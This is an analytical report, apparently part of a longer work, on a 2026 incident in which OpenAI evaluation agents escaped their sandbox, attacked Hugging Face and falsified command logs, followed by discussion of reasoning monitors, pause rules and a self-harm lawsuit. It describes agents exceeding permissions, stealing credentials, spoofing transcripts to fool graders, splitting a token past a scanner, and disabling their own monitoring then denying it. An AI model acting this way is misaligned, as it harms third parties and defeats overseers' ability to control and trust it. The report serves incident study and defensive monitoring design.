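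Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. Accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. The company's technical timeline, quoted at length in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, describes an attempt to steal the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to calculate the flags, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

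### Eight weeks of signals

The agents escaped through Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI hosted so that agents could install programs without contacting the internet directly. Artifactory itself had internet access. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a file there asking other agents for missing data, and others began to leave notes too. On 26 May, agents got Artifactory to send requests to outside addresses for them. EchoLeak had exploited the same kind of weakness in a Microsoft Teams service.

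Around that date, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI does not describe any containment afterward.

On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program probes many machines for services it can connect to. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.

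The agents kept running their own commands on Artifactory until the load brought it down late on 4 July. After another alert on 5 July, responders found unauthorised accounts and add-ons, and recognised that someone had taken control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a new copy with the known vulnerabilities fixed. They also reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that develops Artifactory. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

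By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents were back on the internet. They soon rebuilt the message board by hiding messages in folder names. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed publicly, and shared them on the board. At 04:38 on 11 July, agents made a Hugging Face server return its secret keys, and at 16:07 they ran their first command on one of the company's servers. By 13 July they had run code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected keys to the company's cloud accounts and messaging system.

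Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual requests involving Artifactory's accounts. By then, agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

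On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, and this overlap connected the two incidents. OpenAI's introduction dates the first containment measures to that day, but its table of events shows responders stopping runs on the evening of 19 July.

### The delays and the agents' pace

The times in OpenAI's table give these intervals:

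| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Agents first reach the internet through Artifactory (26 May, 18:24) | OpenAI begins stopping the runs (19 July, 17:37) | 54 days |
| Agents gain administrator rights (26 June, 20:15) | Port-sweep alert (27 June) | At most 28 hours |
| Port-sweep alert (27 June) | Artifactory offline (5 July) | 8 days |
| Agents regain internet access (8 July, 00:06) | Alert about Artifactory's accounts (19 July, 12:03) | 11 days 12 hours |
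| First command on a Hugging Face server (11 July, 16:07) | Alert about Artifactory's accounts (19 July, 12:03) | 7 days 20 hours |
| Alert about Artifactory's accounts (19 July, 12:03) | OpenAI begins stopping the runs (19 July, 17:37) | 5 hours 34 minutes |

In June, nearly all the delay came after the alert. Responders had a warning within about a day of the takeover but didn't discover the takeover until 5 July, so a faster detector would have saved them a day at most. In July, detection took about 50 times as long as the response, so better detection would have helped far more.

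The agents went from running code on one Hugging Face worker to administrative and host-level access across several clusters (groups of linked servers) in under 13 hours. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of their actions. The daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* peaked at 7,677 on 11 July, an average of one action every 11 seconds. At that pace, agents could take about 80 actions between runs of a SIEM rule that runs every 15 minutes, and about 1,800 in the five and a half hours that OpenAI took to respond on 19 July.

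Most of the recovered actions failed, so these numbers overstate the damage. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who found that the agent had made all its destructive requests to the cloud service in a mode that only simulates the result. But a few successful actions can still cause harm. While OpenAI was responding on 19 July, agents read 956 secrets from its cloud storage, including credentials for the sensors of its monitoring tool. They also took full control of one of the machines running Artifactory.

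The delay since May may also have affected the research model behind most of the attack, which had trained while the message board and internet access were available. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the model and found that serious unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply during the run. Training rewarded agents that succeeded by such means, which made the behaviour more likely in later runs. If the team that saw the problem in late May had got it fixed, the model might not have learned some of what it did in July, but OpenAI has not shown how much difference a fix would have made.

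### Why the start dates differ

Accounts of the incident give several start dates because they start from different events. OpenAI starts its account on 8 July, when agents regained internet access, and dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July. Hugging Face starts its account at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, with the first action it recovered from a computer outside both companies. The agents had broken into a customer's application on the cloud service Modal and used it as a base. Hugging Face had no records of earlier events inside OpenAI.

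Hugging Face later corrected its description of the duration, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of those inside Hugging Face. Both companies agree that the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July.

The companies still give different times for the agents' activity on the outside base. According to Dubach, Hugging Face's timeline shows the agents running their first command there with full administrator rights at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI's table lists the first code execution at 08:30 and the first confirmed administrator access at 11:34. The companies worked from different logs and may have required different evidence before calling an event confirmed. The difference hardly affects the delays above, but an investigator who relied on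 OpenAI's times alone could miss several hours of activity.

### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to a system that uses a language model for initial triage. The model reads security records from across the company and separates likely attacks from daily noise. A correlation between several of these signals revealed the intrusion. In a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, Hugging Face explains that defenders had to connect thousands of weak signals while the agent kept trying new paths, with thousands of failed attempts hiding the successful one.

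Hugging Face probably detected the attack between 43 and 58 hours after the first leak of keys, or between 32 and 46 hours after the first command. The company did not state the detection time in its disclosure, but on Thursday 16 July it wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If that means Monday at the earliest, detection came at least 43 hours after the leak. The last recovered action came about 58 hours after the leak, at 14:14 on Monday, the day the company cut off access.

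Part of that time may have passed between an alert and someone responding to it. The agents spread through the clusters over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week". The change suggests that a signal that weekend did not reach anyone promptly. If so, the software may have detected the attack earlier than the company's wording implies.

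Stored records were much more useful after the attack was over. Hugging Face recovered the actions from the agents' own logs on the outside base. There were too many for staff to reconstruct practically by hand, so they used language models to rebuild the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

The first models Hugging Face tried could not help. Reconstructing an attack means giving the model real attack commands, and the safeguards on commercial models blocked these requests. Chemistry classifiers can block toxicologists in the same way. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and this also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. Wijk and colleagues had the same problem at OpenAI until OpenAI gave them access without the cybersecurity classifiers. A company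 that plans to use a language model in an emergency should test beforehand whether the model will accept the material.

### Why OpenAI's alerts did not end the runs

Four things went wrong at OpenAI, and each needs a different remedy.

The agents had internet access for eleven and a half days in July, and OpenAI reports no alert that they set off during that time. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitors of agents' reasoning did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

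Simpler signals were also available. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then went through Artifactory. The blocked attempt could have triggered an alert, since nothing in the sandbox should have needed direct internet access. Artifactory's storage was even more conspicuous. By 20 July, the part that held the message board contained about 20 million files and folders, and Wijk and colleagues' initial inspection suggests that less than 5 percent of the non-message entries came from ordinary use. A rule that counted new folders might have detected the problem without any analysis of the messages.

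People drew the wrong conclusions from the signals they did see. A port sweep is easy to explain as harmless once it has been traced to a hacking test. But responders had also found agents communicating with one another and moving through the network, and the test called for neither. Knowing which evaluation had caused the alert did not establish whether its agents were allowed to do these things.

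The response on 5 July was much more thorough, but it treated the incident like an ordinary break-in. Closing the hole and revoking the stolen credentials normally shuts an intruder out, at least for a while, but two days later OpenAI itself started new agents on the same kind of task. These agents were just as persistent and still had access to a service connected to the internet, and they found another way out within about a day. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or how important the agents' communication was, although a team had seen the board in May and responders had found it in June.

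It is less clear how much a lack of authority or tools contributed. OpenAI does not report that anybody tried and failed to stop the June evaluation, so the decision to let it run seems to have been a mistake of judgement. Since the incident, OpenAI has promised clearer rules about who can stop a run, and is developing a tool that can halt evaluations across the company by type. Both measures suggest that runs had been too hard to stop. The July shutdown also took several steps. OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July and blocked new ones by the 20th. By the 23rd, it reported having shut down all work with the model family, but it then found another version still running and shut that down on the 29th.

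OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards it uses in its products, partly for a good reason. A classifier that blocks hacking would have blocked the test itself, and the company would have learned little about what the model can do. But testing whether an agent can attack a program inside its sandbox does not require letting it attack the package store next to it. OpenAI could have allowed attacks on the test's target and still checked every action directed elsewhere, for instance with Auto-review, which did well on recordings of the incident.

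In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that agents attacked infrastructure outside their task less than 1 percent as often when they had the instructions and software that it uses in production. Even that rate may be too high for evaluations on this scale. One percent of the 700 attackers would be seven agents, and a single agent had found the 14 credentials that the others used. Seven agents would probably have achieved less without hundreds of others to help, but OpenAI would still have needed a way to notice and stop them.

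Stopping the June run might not have prevented the July attack, because the later agents ran in new evaluations and used a different flaw. The decision to resume evaluations on 7 July mattered more. OpenAI knew by then that agents had taken over Artifactory, and it could have kept the evaluations paused until they no longer depended on a service with internet access. It removed Artifactory from the environment entirely after 20 July. Doing so two weeks earlier would have delayed some tests and made it harder for agents to install software. Waiting led to a company-wide response and a pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release, which OpenAI says delayed its research at significant cost.

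This comparison benefits from hindsight, because on-call staff cannot stop every run that sets off an alarm. A simple rule is to stop a run if

probability that the alert is serious > cost of stopping / cost of the incident

If a serious incident would do 1,000 times as much harm as interrupting an evaluation, even a 1 percent chance of one would justify stopping. Responders who had just learned that agents were moving through the network could reasonably have put the chance above 1 percent. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in a shorter account published the same day it made the stronger claim that they "should have".

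### False entries in the agents' records

Wijk and colleagues reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, the stored records of an agent's reasoning, commands and results. In at least 96 of them, or about 7 percent, the agent had falsified part of the record of its commands. Investigators usually treat such logs as reliable records of what happened.

The agents did this by breaking out of their containers and replacing part of the software that ran their commands. An agent could then appear to issue one command while the machine ran another. In one test, the visible command should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". The steps that set up the deception remained visible in the transcript, and all the cases the researchers found were small, obvious experiments. Some agents had tried to erase earlier entries, but the researchers found none that had succeeded. They could not rule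 out falsification subtle enough to escape their search.

The agents' reasoning showed that they intended to deceive the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the agents were trying to deceive human investigators, but a false entry can mislead a person just as easily.

OpenAI was more reassuring in its technical report, writing that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This is hard to reconcile with the outside findings, because the false results appeared in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied, and Wijk and colleagues believed that a scoring model would have used transcripts like these. OpenAI may keep another record that the technique did not reach, or its statement may cover only the attempts that its own review found. Outsiders would need to know how OpenAI produces each log to settle the question.

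These agents resemble Anderson's clandestine user. One protection is to record the same activity in two places and compare the records. If a transcript shows a harmless command but the network gateway records a large upload at that moment, the mismatch justifies an alert. The second record has to be outside the agent's reach. A sensor in the operating system would have recorded the real commands behind the falsified transcripts, but it could no longer be trusted on the machine that agents took over on 19 July.

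Hugging Face's reconstruction warrants similar caution because its main source was a log on a computer that the agents controlled. However, the two companies worked from different records and agree on the main events of 11–13 July, so falsified entries are unlikely to have distorted the overall account.

### What the outside researchers could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and accepted no payment apart from free use of its models. OpenAI set the period they could study, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. The agreed scope covered what the agents did and why. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its investigation, the events of May, and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

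The history of alerts and responses therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated its key findings. Hugging Face can confirm some of the July events because it found the same stolen credentials and OpenAI's Artifactory address in its own investigation. But nobody has published an independent account of what responders knew on 27 June or why they let the evaluation continue.

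Even within their scope, the researchers depended on OpenAI for data. They could request datasets but couldn't search its systems themselves, and they had no access to the model that drove most of the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They estimate that their transcripts captured a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. Some agents' containers had reset, wiping recent entries.

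Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too many for three people to read. The researchers gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also supplied about 5 percent of the agents in the attack, and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. The model made mistakes that they sometimes noticed only much later, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent in the transcript. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the model failed to make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis but said they might have missed some.

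The broad findings are still convincing because they don't depend on one model's interpretation. The messages exist, and the researchers traced a random sample of them back to the agents that wrote them. The researchers' explanations of why agents joined the attack are less certain because they rely more on excerpts that GPT-5.6 Sol selected and summarised.

### Ordinary detection rules against a fast attacker

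Elastic, which sells SIEM software, argues that its existing rules already cover the types of behaviour seen in the attack, and matches each stage to rules that customers can switch on. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* takes a similar view of the techniques and argues that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new. Hugging Face puts more weight on speed, arguing in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that attacks at machine speed make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders" because agents can test more paths and replace failed ones faster.

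The events at OpenAI support part of Elastic's case, because conventional monitoring detected three familiar signs of trouble: a port sweep, a service failure and unusual account requests. But Elastic chose its matching rules after Hugging Face had published the attack step by step, and it has a product to sell. A rule that matches a known attack may also match much harmless activity. Hugging Face's servers routinely process datasets from strangers, so a rule about unusual file reads could produce many false alarms.

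A fast attacker also gives a detector more chances to catch it. If a set of rules recognised only 1 percent of the agents' actions and its misses were independent, the first alert would come after 19 minutes on average at the pace of 11 July, about 320 actions an hour. The misses probably weren't independent, because the agents repeated techniques and a rule that missed one attempt would often miss the next. Some of the recovered actions also happened on the outside base, where Hugging Face had no sensors. Even so, a monitor that can connect failed attempts would be likely to notice thousands of them.

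Speed mainly reduces the time available to respond. The first keys leaked at 04:38 on 11 July, and the agents posted the stolen credentials on their message board 26 minutes later. An analyst paged immediately might just have replaced them in time. The agents took another eleven hours to run their first command on a Hugging Face server, and they gained an administrator's view of a whole cluster around midnight. A person who saw an alert early on Saturday would have had most of the day to prevent the wider intrusion, even if the first keys were already lost.

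Automation could help with those first 26 minutes. A SOAR playbook could revoke a server's keys as soon as the server returned them to an outside user, with no analyst involved. A false alarm would interrupt dataset processing until the server received new keys. Hugging Face could reduce the disruption by giving each server short-lived keys with very limited access. Leaked keys would then also be less useful to an attacker before any alarm went off.

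## OpenAI's review of agents' reasoning within 30 minutes

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company already had a monitor that read agents' reasoning, but it had not connected the monitor to the evaluations in which those agents ran. The monitor reviews an agent's work sooner than a nightly log analysis would, but later than a check before every command. A language model reads the record of an agent's session soon after the session ends, and a person examines anything suspicious. Because the agent never waits for this review, it can do harm before anyone knows, but the monitor can assess the whole session, including the agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts.

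### The monitor of March 2026

IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes the version of the monitor that OpenAI disclosed in March 2026 for agents that write code inside the company. Some of these agents can read the code of the safeguards that constrain them and might try to alter it. The monitor, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, received the full conversation, the chain of thought, and every tool call with its result. Within 30 minutes of the end of a session, it assigned a category and a severity level and alerted staff to suspicious cases. Staff saw only those cases, which limited how much of their colleagues' work they read.

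In five months the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. None reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserved for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 reached the moderate level, many because staff were testing the system. That is about seven a day, or fewer than one in 10,000 sessions, so people could investigate each one.

So few alerts could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed a lot, and OpenAI had little evidence about how much it missed. The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, but employees report what they notice, and conspicuous incidents are also easier for a monitor to catch. Even if the reports had been a random sample of incidents, catching all of, say, 50 would rule out only miss rates above about 6 percent. The monitor also got a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage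 code, but OpenAI noted that the test was easier than real use in several respects. The company acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure the miss rate on real traffic.

OpenAI said its monitor did not cover less than 0.1 percent of internal coding traffic. That could still be thousands of sessions in every 10 million, mostly from custom or local setups, where agents may also have unusual permissions. In August, OpenAI said that its monitoring before the July incident had covered "a significant majority" of internal coding use. METR later estimated that only about 75 to 94 percent of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

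### What a whole session can reveal

An agent can hide its purpose from a check that examines one command at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions from the server that scored its task. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token. The agent then split the token into two fragments, disguised them, and joined them only when its program ran, so the complete token never appeared in the code. Programs constantly join pieces of text, so that step alone would not reveal the agent's purpose. The full session did reveal it, because it showed that the scanner had just blocked that token and that the agent had written openly about working around the scanner.

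Weak signs can also add up over a session. Suppose one session in 10,000 involves an attempt to get around a safeguard, and a certain odd step is three times as common in those sessions as in ordinary ones. One such step raises the probability of an attempt to only about 3 in 10,000. Ten different steps of this kind, if they are independent, raise the odds to

(1 / 9,999) × 3¹⁰ ≈ 5.9 to 1

which is a probability of about 86 percent. A reviewer that judged each command separately would have little reason to stop any of the ten. In practice the steps are not independent, because an agent that is stuck on a harmless fault may also try one odd thing after another, so a monitor needs more evidence than this calculation suggests.

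OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for very long tasks after incidents like the one with the token. Before restoring limited access, it added a monitor that follows the session as it runs. The monitor can pause the agent by itself and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. The March version only raised alerts, and it did so after the session had ended.

Another OpenAI incident shows why it helps to monitor a session while it runs. The user had told an agent to post its results only to Slack, but the agent also set out to submit them to a public contest on the code-sharing site GitHub, whose rules called for this. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox. Even a fairly slow monitor could have noticed the search during that hour, before the agent made an upload that could not be undone. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had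 already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity, which is generous. In one miss, the agent issued a command to kill every process it could on its machine, which did no damage only because the command timed out. In another, it connected to other machines in its owner's area without a good reason and tried to enter some that belonged to other employees. Some of the improvement could also be chance, because the model doesn't repeat the same actions on every replay.

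### The price of reading everything

A monitor that reads a session once, at the end, processes each token once. A monitor that follows the session has to look back at the earlier part each time, or it loses the context that makes it useful. If it makes k evenly spaced reviews of a session of L tokens, and starts from the beginning each time, it reads

L × (k + 1) / 2

tokens in total. For a session with 200 commands and 1,000 tokens per command, the choices are:

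| Reviews | Tokens read | Average wait after a bad command |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 200,000 | About 100 commands |
| Every 20 commands | 1.1 million | About 10 commands |
| After every command | 20.1 million | Only the time the review takes |

Compared with one review at the end, reviewing after every command takes about 100 times as much reading. Reviewing every 20 commands takes five and a half times as much and shortens the wait by 90%. Reusing earlier computation, as auto mode does, would reduce this work. The monitor could also keep a summary of earlier steps, but the summary may omit a detail that later matters.

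Reviews slow the task only if the agent has to wait for them. If each wait lasts 10 seconds, 200 reviews would add 33 minutes, and ten would add less than two minutes.

OpenAI's newer system uses several layers to try to limit the computing power needed for review. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, it starts with probes on the model's internal activity, much like Anthropic's cascade for chatbot answers. Reviewer models examine the reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript to decide whether a person should step in. In August OpenAI said it was devoting significantly more computing power to this monitoring, but gave no figure.

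### The August rules and their three clocks

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for strengthening its safeguards: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. The company told reporters that the changes were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

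The new rules closed the monitoring gap that the July agents had passed through. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all evaluations and reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts) in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models of Astra's class, it requires monitoring whenever they use tools.

OpenAI also set deadlines for its staff. Several of its deadlines are 30 minutes long, which makes them easy to confuse:

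| Rule | The clock starts when | Within 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Review (March) | The session ends | The monitor reviews the session |
| Notification (August) | The system surfaces concerning activity | Staff receive a notice, as a goal |
| Pause (August) | Staff receive a page about a severe alert | They pause the activity unless they can establish that the alert is false |

None of these time limits starts when the harmful action occurs. Under the March system, a harmful action ten minutes into a four-hour session could go unreviewed for another 4 hours and 20 minutes. Under the August rules, if the monitor spots the action immediately but everyone takes the full time allowed, the pause comes an hour later. At the pace of 11 July, agents could take about 320 actions in that hour. The most severe alerts page staff day and night, so the notice should often arrive sooner.

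The pause rule matters most because it changes what happens when staff are unsure. In June, responders traced an alert to a hacking evaluation and saw no need to stop the evaluation. Now they need a reason to let the activity continue. The rule will interrupt some harmless work, but staff can resume a paused evaluation once they understand the alert.

The rule still depends on somebody answering the page, so OpenAI was working on software to terminate an evaluation if the people paged did not respond within a short time. The company described fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as an end goal.

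### Whether the monitor would have caught the July attack

In August, OpenAI claimed that its new monitor would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. It based this claim on its own test, using records of the incident. In October, it gave more detail about a replay with the expanded system. Business Today reports that the alert in the replay came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach.

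These figures are hard to reconcile with the table of events in OpenAI's technical report. Agents regained internet access at 00:06 on 8 July, and Hugging Face's first keys leaked at 04:38 on 11 July. An alert half an hour after the agents got online would have come 76 hours before the leak, so "more than 30" would be an odd way to describe the gap. The replay may start from a later escape, such as the one on the night of 9 July, when an agent got around a blocked connection. In that case, the alert would have come almost two days after agents first reached the internet and hours after they had taken over a Modal customer's application, but still early enough to protect Hugging Face.

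Hindsight weakens the claim more. OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour, at least for its reviews of past training. If the tested version included those improvements, it was tested partly on behaviour it had already been improved to detect. The replay also doesn't show how many harmless evaluations the monitor would flag, which matters because nearly every agent in a hacking test reasons about attacks. Outside researchers did not check the claim because OpenAI's safeguards were beyond their scope.

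Even so, a monitor without this tuning might have caught the attack, because the agents described it openly. One wrote that it was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked token and that this was "arguably unauthorized".

### A fast alert and a slow stop

In September 2026, a model in training exploited a mistake in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates web names into network addresses, and reached the live internet. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. However, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), which appears to describe the same incident, reports that the agent ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it.

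If the two and a half hours began with the escape, the agent kept running for more than two hours after someone had started investigating. The August rule calls for a pause within 30 minutes of a page unless staff can show that the alert is false, and this alert was correct. Either the responders missed the deadline or OpenAI did not treat the alert as one of the most severe, which would be surprising for an agent on the open internet. An automatic pause at the moment of the flag would have stopped the agent at least two and a quarter hours sooner, while a faster monitor could have saved at most 15 minutes.

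Automatic pausing is also less drastic than automatic termination, because the work can continue from the same point after a false alarm. OpenAI's monitor for long tasks could already pause them automatically. OpenAI may be more reluctant to allow this in training, where many agents run together and stopping all of them leaves expensive machines idle. Pausing only the suspicious agent would cost much less, but it would not be enough if that agent had already shared its method of escape with others.

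There is no sign that automatic shutdown has become general. The system that OpenAI described in October alerts people, who then decide what to do. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026) reports that two internal coding agents weakened the company's monitoring during their tasks that month, and that neither run was stopped automatically. In one case, on 3 October, the agent interpreted an instruction not to send Slack messages too broadly. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one of the agents later denied what it had done. OpenAI has since revised a review check for its coding agents. Both cases involved coding tasks, so they do not show whether OpenAI can now terminate an unanswered evaluation automatically.

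An automatic stop needs more than a good monitor, because an agent that can switch off the monitor can prevent the alert that triggers the stop. Developers can keep the monitor's settings outside the agent's permissions and make the agent's tools reject commands whenever the monitor stops reporting. Work would then halt every time the monitor crashed, which gives the company a good reason to keep it reliable.

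### Dependence on readable reasoning

Reading the chain of thought helps only as long as agents write down what they are about to do, and training can stop them from doing so. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it, and the monitor would then detect less cheating even though the model's behaviour had not changed.

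In its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) counted it in OpenAI's favour that the company had refrained from training against the chain of thought. The model sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. That inference holds only where a monitor is running. On 26 June, the day METR published its assessment, agents in an unmonitored evaluation took over OpenAI's package store.

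OpenAI's plans since July could make this restraint harder to maintain. The company is adding graders that reward a model for how it completes a task as well as for the result, and reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour during training. The reasoning may stay readable if these score only actions, but if they also score the reasoning, models could learn to hide what the monitor is meant to detect.

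GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is reportedly harder to monitor than that of earlier models. If so, the replay of the July incident may overstate how well the same monitor would work now, because the replayed records came from other models and were unusually frank.

The monitor is also a language model, so it may share blind spots with the agents it monitors, especially when the same company trained both. An agent that suspects it is being monitored could also write misleading reasoning. Using several monitors built on different models would help, but would take more computing. OpenAI is also adding safeguards that don't depend on what the agent writes: sensors on the machines that run agents, and tripwires based on deception. A tripwire can be as simple as a fake password that no legitimate task requires, so any attempt to use it is a reason to stop the agent.

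## Chatbot conversations flagged for self-harm without timely intervention

OpenAI apparently took more than two hours to stop the agent that its monitor flagged in September 2026. Responding to flagged chatbot conversations can take far longer. Matthew and Maria Raine allege that OpenAI's software flagged messages in their son Adam's ChatGPT conversations for months, and that the company never stopped a conversation. Adam died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August.

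### What the Raines allege

OpenAI's moderation system scores messages and uploaded images for categories such as violence and self-harm. According to the family's *First Amended Complaint* (2025), the system flagged 377 messages for self-harm between September 2024 and April 2025, including 181 that scored above 50 percent and 23 above 90 percent. Flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. Tech Policy Press reported the same totals from the original complaint.

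If these figures are right, the system flagged the conversations almost immediately, but no response followed. The scores had no more effect than an unread log, and a faster detector would have made no difference.

A high score means the software is confident that a message concerns self-harm, not that the writer is about to act. A novelist's draft could also score above 90 percent. OpenAI could have asked a person to read the 23 highest-scoring messages, though it could not reasonably have called an ambulance for each one. ChatGPT's stored notes about Adam allegedly included his age, which would have been another reason to review the messages.

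The complaint also alleges that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. ChatGPT's count is weak evidence of encouragement, because it would include messages that urged him to seek help. The content of its replies is stronger evidence, and the Raines quote several that discouraged him from confiding in his family.

### OpenAI's answer and the state of the case

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company told the court the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from several years before he first used it. OpenAI also argues that he broke its terms of service, which forbid asking for advice about self-harm (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). The family's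 lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI programmed it to act. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal.

Both sides' numbers could be accurate. Even if each of 100 referrals had answered a different flagged message, about 270 flagged messages would have received no referral, though many may not have needed one. A referral that someone has already ignored dozens of times is unlikely to work the next time. The terms of service may matter for liability, but they are a poor safeguard because few people in a crisis will consult them.

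In February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raines' case, whose allegations remain unproven. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, filed three more suits in October and expects them to join the same proceeding. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately that week. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families who do not yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible.

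### How risk builds over a conversation

Earlier context matters much more for judging the danger in a conversation with a distressed person than for judging instructions for making a nerve agent, which are dangerous whoever reads them. For example, "I'm so tired of all this" could refer to a week of exams or to months of despair.

The last photograph Adam uploaded, on the morning he died, allegedly scored 0 percent for self-harm. No threshold applied to that score alone could have flagged the photograph, although the earlier messages made its meaning clear. A monitor that kept a running total of the earlier scores could have triggered an alert weeks before.

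Such a monitor could compare each user with their own past, as Anderson's program did in 1980. If a user averages 2.5 flagged messages a week and the flags arrive independently, ten or more in one week will occur by chance about once in 3,600 weeks. Among a million users with that average, a rule that alerts at ten would produce about 280 false alarms a week, few enough for people to read. The actual number would be higher because real flags cluster on bad evenings. The rule would also miss someone who is already in crisis when they start using the chatbot, since they have no quieter weeks for comparison. But a rise from three flags a week to 20 would probably have triggered it.

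Because the build-up was slow, after-the-fact analysis is more useful here than it was for EchoLeak or the deleted databases. Even a nightly analysis of the logs could have detected the rise in time for someone to help. In the final hours, only a check on each reply could have been fast enough.

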